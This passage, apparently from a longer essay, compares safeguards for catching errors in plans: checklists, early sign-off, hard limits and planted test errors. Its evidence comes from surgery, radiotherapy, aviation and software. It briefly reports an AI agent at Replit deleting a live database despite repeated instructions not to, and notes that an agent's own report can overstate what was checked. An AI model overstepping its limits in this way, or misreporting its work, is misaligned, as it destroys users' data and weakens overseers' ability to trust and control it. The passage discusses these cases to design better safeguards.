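| Haugen and colleagues | 19.9% | 11.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The two changes in Ontario and the fall in deaths in Norway were not statistically significant. The Norwegian figure of 11.5% covers only operations where the team used all three parts of the list. Across all operations after the list was introduced, complications fell by 7.5 percentage points, to about 12.4%. This figure is fairer because teams may skip the list in the most hurried cases. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that improvements in adverse events after surgery were inconsistent.

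Critics of the Ontario study, writing for the Canadian health-care publisher Longwoods, objected to its method and feared that it would harm patients. One of them had helped introduce the checklist across Canada. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports on an editorial about the study by the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape. The main complaint was that hospitals probably used the checklist less often than they reported. Nearly all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using it in at least 99% of operations.

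False reports of compliance can explain only part of the result. At the eight original hospitals, complications fell by 36% from the earlier rate. If only half of Ontario's teams had really used the list, with the same benefit, complications should have fallen by about 18%, but the study's confidence interval rules out a fall of much more than 10%. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, since about 60% of them went home the same day, but that doesn't fully explain the result either, because the patients who stayed in hospital showed no clear benefit. The 2009 study may have overstated the effect, or hospitals that choose to use a checklist may use it better than those required to use one.

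### A ticked box and a completed check

Checklist records can overstate what teams do. For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, the Copenhagen researchers Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) filmed 45 gynaecological operations at a hospital where a nurse ticks off a 28-item version of the checklist on a computer. The videos showed that teams completed 47% of the items, while the records listed 89% as completed.

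The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud, so they counted silent checks as omissions, and the true completion rate could be higher. But silent checks can't explain why the records show the final pause in 93% of operations and the video in only 80%. The pause before the incision covered eight items and typically lasted about 42 seconds. In *Mining the Gap*, Turley and Brindle (2026) discuss a similar gap in a Belgian team's 212 procedures, where more experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the list.

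Depending on its wording, a checklist item can prompt a check or record that someone has done it. A tired physicist can tick a record such as "Margins checked: yes" without opening the plan, and an auditor will count it as a check. A prompt such as "What is the margin at the back of the prostate, and what does the directive require?" takes longer to answer, but the physicist has to find two numbers, which anyone can compare later. An AI agent's own report can also produce a tick, as in the Magentic-UI study.

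### A checklist for code review

Prompts can help only if the reviewer knows what a right answer looks like. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested this with 150 developers, most of them experienced. Each reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website, in which the researchers had planted two security flaws. The code wrote users' passwords into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, a method that attackers can break.

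One group received no special instructions. The second was told to look for security flaws. The third received the same instruction and a general 22-item checklist, and the fourth received the instruction and a seven-item checklist tailored to this code. Both checklists included items that pointed to the planted flaws.

| Group | Developers | Found the logged passwords | Found the use of MD5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
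| No special instructions | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Told to look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Told to look, with 22-item list | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Told to look, with 7-item list | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The share of flaws found rose from 12% without the instruction to 54% with it, about four and a half times as high. Braz and colleagues say the instruction made developers eight times as likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The checklists added no detectable benefit, though the groups were small enough to hide a moderate one. The experiment didn't count sound lines wrongly flagged, so the instruction may have increased those errors.

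Developers who missed MD5 mostly said they lacked the knowledge. A checklist item asking whether the encryption is up to date can't help someone who doesn't know that MD5 is broken. The radiotherapy residents had the same problem when the short checklist reminded them to check the target. One developer in the uninstructed group assumed there would be a separate security assessment, much as physicists assumed that a physician had approved the contours.

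Earlier experiments with checklists in formal code inspections also had mixed results. Braz and colleagues cite one experiment in which students using a checklist found more faults and raised half as many false alarms, and three that found no significant difference.

Telling reviewers what to look for takes little effort, and it may well work for other kinds of plan. It works less well when there are many things to look for, and a plan can go wrong in dozens of ways. A reviewer told to concentrate on all of them is hardly better off than one with no instructions.

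A checklist also needs plans that resemble one another. Every radiotherapy plan has a prescription, a target and a set of beams, so the reviewer knows where to look for each item. An agent's plan for a family holiday has almost nothing in common with its plan for moving a database. A checklist for both could include only general questions, such as what the plan assumes, and the reviewer would have to think of the answers.

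### Approving the premises before the plan

Early sign-off deals with errors that are easier to see before planning than after it. The best evidence comes from peer review of contours and prescriptions in radiotherapy. Hughes, Razavian and colleagues (2024), in *Radiologist Involvement in Radiation Oncology Peer Review*, combined 31 studies covering 39,509 cases. Review led to a change or a recommended change in 43.5% of cases when it came before planning, 11.4% when it came afterwards, and 21.0% in studies that mixed the two.

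Timing probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because the studies came from different hospitals and covered different cancers. The rate of change was 44.9% for head and neck cancers, where the anatomy is intricate, and 15.9% in studies that covered many kinds of cancer. A radiologist joined the review in six studies, all of early review, and these had a rate of 49.4%, compared with 25.0% for the rest.

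A comparison within one clinic avoids some of these problems. *The Impact of Transitioning to Prospective Contouring and Planning Rounds* reports that reviewers at the clinic's old meetings recommended changes for only 9 of 1,623 patients (0.6%), all of them minor. After the clinic moved most reviews to before planning, the reviews led to major changes for 2.6% of patients and minor changes for 2.1%. Reviewers also examined each case in more detail at the new meetings, so the earlier timing may not explain the whole increase.

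Chera and colleagues described a reluctance to change a plan late, which may explain part of the difference. Farris, Razavian and colleagues (2022) note in *Head and neck radiotherapy quality assurance conference for dedicated review* that clinicians may not make a late correction at all.

However, the surgeons' edits showed that a change doesn't always correct an error. Early reviewers may suggest more changes based on personal preference because changes are so easy to make at that point. None of these studies used planted errors, so they don't show what share of wrong contours early review catches.

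Early review also takes staff time. *Analysis of a real time group consensus peer review process* (Albert, Duggar and colleagues, 2018) found that group review at the University of Mississippi took an average of eight minutes per case. It led to changes in 23.3% of all plans and major changes in 8.2%. That is about 34 minutes of meeting time for each changed plan and 98 minutes for each major change. If six people attend, each major change takes nearly ten hours of staff time. *Optimizing peer review rounds in radiation oncology* lists scheduling problems, discussions that run over time and patchy attendance among the obstacles.

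If automated planning software can produce a new plan in minutes, a late correction no longer wastes hours of a planner's work. But some errors, such as the wrong margin in Court and colleagues' study, are still much harder to see in the finished plan than on the request form.

Reviewers need the reasons behind a plan as well as its numbers. *Radiotherapy target volume definition and peer review* (2022), guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, calls for a note with each course of treatment that explains how and why the doctor defined the target. A later reviewer who sees an unusually small margin can then find out whether it was deliberate.

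In software, the equivalent is to approve a written specification before anyone writes code. A specification for the insurance program described earlier would include the instruction to divide the premium by the actual number of days in the year. An insurance expert who can't read code could approve or correct that instruction.

Some companies write specifications precisely enough for a computer to test them. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Chris Newcombe and colleagues, 2015) describes doing this in the language TLA+. A program explores the sequences of events that a design allows and looks for any that break a stated rule. In the design of one database, it found a fault that could lose data but took at least 35 steps to appear. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed it. The program can check only the rules that people write down, so someone still has to decide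 whether those are the right ones.

Early sign-off works best when people can settle the premises in advance. A doctor can prescribe a dose before planning starts, but a developer often discovers what the software should do only after seeing a version of it. Premises may also change after sign-off. If a dispatcher approves a route based on a forecast, the approval should lapse when the forecast changes. Early approval can make later reviewers less careful, too, if they treat the premises as settled.

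### Limits that apply whatever the plan says

Reviewers will still miss some errors, but a hard limit can reduce the damage. In some robot-assisted knee replacements, the surgeon moves a cutting tool on a robotic arm, which moves freely within the planned zone and resists or stops the tool at the edge. In a small randomised trial published in 2006, Justin Cobb and colleagues used a robot of this kind, the Acrobot, for partial knee replacements. All 13 robot-assisted knees ended up within 2 degrees of the planned leg alignment, compared with 6 of the 15 done conventionally.

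The trial measured how closely the result matched the plan, not whether the plan was right. If the planned alignment is poor, the robot helps the surgeon reproduce it accurately.

Many Airbus airliners have a different kind of limit, called *flight-envelope protection*, in which computers block commands that would stall the aircraft, overstress it or bank it too steeply. These limits don't depend on the route, so they still apply when the route is wrong, but they can't correct it. At Cali, an aircraft with this protection would still have turned towards the wrong beacon.

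For software agents, the usual hard limit is restricted permission. The agent gets a password that lets it read a database but not change it, or it works on a copy of the program and can't merge its changes. The computer has to enforce the limit, because an agent that is only told not to delete data can still delete it. In July 2025, an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had told it repeatedly not to make changes. Replit responded by separating the databases that its agents use for development from live ones.

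Permissions have two gaps that matter for plans. They apply to single actions, so they can allow actions that are harmful only in combination. An agent that may read customer records and send email can leak the records without exceeding either permission. Permissions also can't add a missing step. A spending cap would have limited the bank customer's losses if the agent had bought too many euros, but it would not have made the agent carry out the forgotten sale.

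A limit has to allow legitimate differences between plans, so errors can fall within it, as the 3-millimetre margin on Court and colleagues' request form did.

A hard limit can cause harm when it relies on a wrong premise and a person can't overrule it at once. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising over the Indian Ocean when one of its three air-data units began sending false readings. The flight computers responded as if the wings were close to stalling and pushed the nose down, twice. The captain reported that pulling back on the control had no effect at first. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. The software could filter out a single false spike, but not two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The bureau knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, so the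 protection may well have prevented more harm than it caused.

Boeing's 777 instead lets a pilot override the limits by using more force. That helps when the limit is wrong, but people also override limits that are right. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner documented this in their 1993 investigation of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. In one accident in Texas, the machine stopped with an obscure error message. The operator, who was used to frequent, harmless stoppages, pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second overdose.

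The Therac-20, the predecessor of the Therac-25, had one of the same software faults. Separate hardware prevented its beam from firing in a dangerous configuration, so the fault blew fuses instead of injuring patients. The Therac-25 left out that hardware and relied on software.

A hard limit carries over to another field if someone can define the forbidden action in terms a machine can measure, and if stopping is safe. A surgical saw can stop at any moment, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, so its computers have to take another action, which can be wrong. An agent that loses its permission halfway through moving a database may leave the data split between two places.

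### Why people miss rare errors

Planted errors are most useful where real ones are rare, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched for tools in images resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) notes that breast cancer is rarer still, with about 115 cases per 100,000 people in Australia, and that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

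This is partly because people demand more evidence before they object. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that no target is there. They also raise fewer false alarms.

If the effect applies to plans, the detection rates in radiotherapy studies are higher than a working clinic would achieve, because serious errors are much rarer there. All six charts in Gopan and colleagues' study contained errors, as did a quarter of the plans in Court and colleagues' study. But the evidence for the effect comes from visual search, which is a different task from reviewing a plan. Minor errors are also common in real plans, so physicists are used to finding something.

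Airports counter the effect with *threat image projection*, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or a bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, a message immediately explains that the threat was not real. Many countries require the system, and airports also use it to identify screeners who detect too few threats, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Some of the images look unrealistic, so screeners could learn to recognise the tests instead of the threats.

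Planted targets can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays that did contain a T, each followed by feedback, raised the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed rare, so the students had become better at finding the T, not just more willing to report one.

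The benefit was narrow, however. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked at as many items as before but looked first at those that resembled the usual planted target, which may explain the narrow benefit. They failed to look at the target in 12.5% of cases, compared with 17.8% without planted targets.

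A hospital that plants only wrong doses might therefore train its physicists to find wrong doses without helping them find wrong margins. Planting targets is also not always the best use of time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding them to a simulated screening task did not catch more cancers than having two people read each image.

### What 20 out of 20 means

As a measurement, planted errors need large numbers. If a reviewer misses a share $m$ of errors, independently each time, the chance of finding all $n$ planted errors is $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

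$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 20$, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 13.9%, so a physicist who finds all 20 planted errors could still be missing about one error in seven. A single miss in 20 raises the limit to about 22%. It takes 59 planted errors without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

These figures apply to the mix of errors planted. If the 20 planted errors consist of five types with four of each, a reviewer who catches all four of one type could still miss 53% of errors of that type.

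Collecting enough data takes time. A physicist who reviews 1,000 plans a year, with an error planted in one plan in 50, will see only 20 planted errors in that time. Planting more would produce enough data sooner, but it would take up more working time and make errors seem more common than they are. A department can combine its physicists' results to learn how well it does as a whole, but the combined results won't show which of them needs help.

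Reviewers can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain, a method the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed in the 1970s. If they find 15 of 20 planted bugs and six real ones, they have probably found about three quarters of the real bugs, so there were about eight and about two are left. The estimate is too low if the planted bugs are easier to find than the real ones, which is likely, because people plant the kinds of bugs they already know about.

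Reviewers also need to see sound plans during the same test, so that it measures false alarms as well as misses.

### Keeping planted faults out of real work

Planting errors is safer in baggage screening than in most plans. The projected bomb exists only on the screen, so a screener who misses it lets nothing dangerous onto the aircraft. A wrong dose planted in a real patient's plan could reach the patient. If physicists catch 67% of planted errors, as Gopan and colleagues found, about seven of every 20 planted in a year would pass review, so something other than the reviewer has to keep them from causing harm.

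Hospitals can avoid the danger by planting errors only in the plans of invented patients, whom nobody can treat by mistake. If the test has to use a real patient's plan, a copy is safer than the original. A hidden mark on the copy can make the treatment machine refuse it, which is a hard limit that keeps the planted error from reaching the patient. Someone outside the review should also keep a list of the planted errors, tell the reviewer about each one right after the decision, and confirm its removal.

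Software is easy to copy, but consent still matters when reviewers are tested with planted errors. In 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, to see whether they would notice. The researchers said they stepped in before anyone merged the flaws, but they had not asked the maintainers for consent. In 2021 a leading maintainer banned contributions from the university, and volunteers rechecked more than 400 of its earlier changes. A company that tests its own developers can tell them in advance that some changes will contain planted bugs, without saying which.

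### What each safeguard needs

The four safeguards depend on different conditions:

| Safeguard | Standard plan format | Known failure types | Time | Ability to undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checklist | Needed, so that each item has a place to look | Needed | Minutes for each plan | Not needed before the plan takes effect |
| Early sign-off | Needed for the request, not the plan | Helpful | A pause before planning | Needed if the premises change later |
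| Hard limit | Not needed | Only the harm has to be known, not its cause | Almost none during the work | Not needed, but stopping must be safe |
| Planted errors | Needed, so that the faults look real | Needed | Months or years of results | Needed, to remove every planted fault |

A hard limit depends least on the plan and the reviewer, so it suits work where plans vary widely and actions follow quickly, such as an AI agent's. It also does the least to make the plan correct. Checklists and planted errors suit fields that produce the same kind of plan thousands of times and keep records of what went wrong. These include radiotherapy and some parts of software development, such as routine changes to server settings, but not software development as a whole.

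In online adaptive radiotherapy, plans have a standard format and their failures are well studied, but the team has only minutes to review each plan. The team can approve the margins before the first session and practise on planted errors in an emulator between patients. A long checklist would be harder to use, because the patient's bladder keeps filling during the review and the plan may no longer fit the anatomy.
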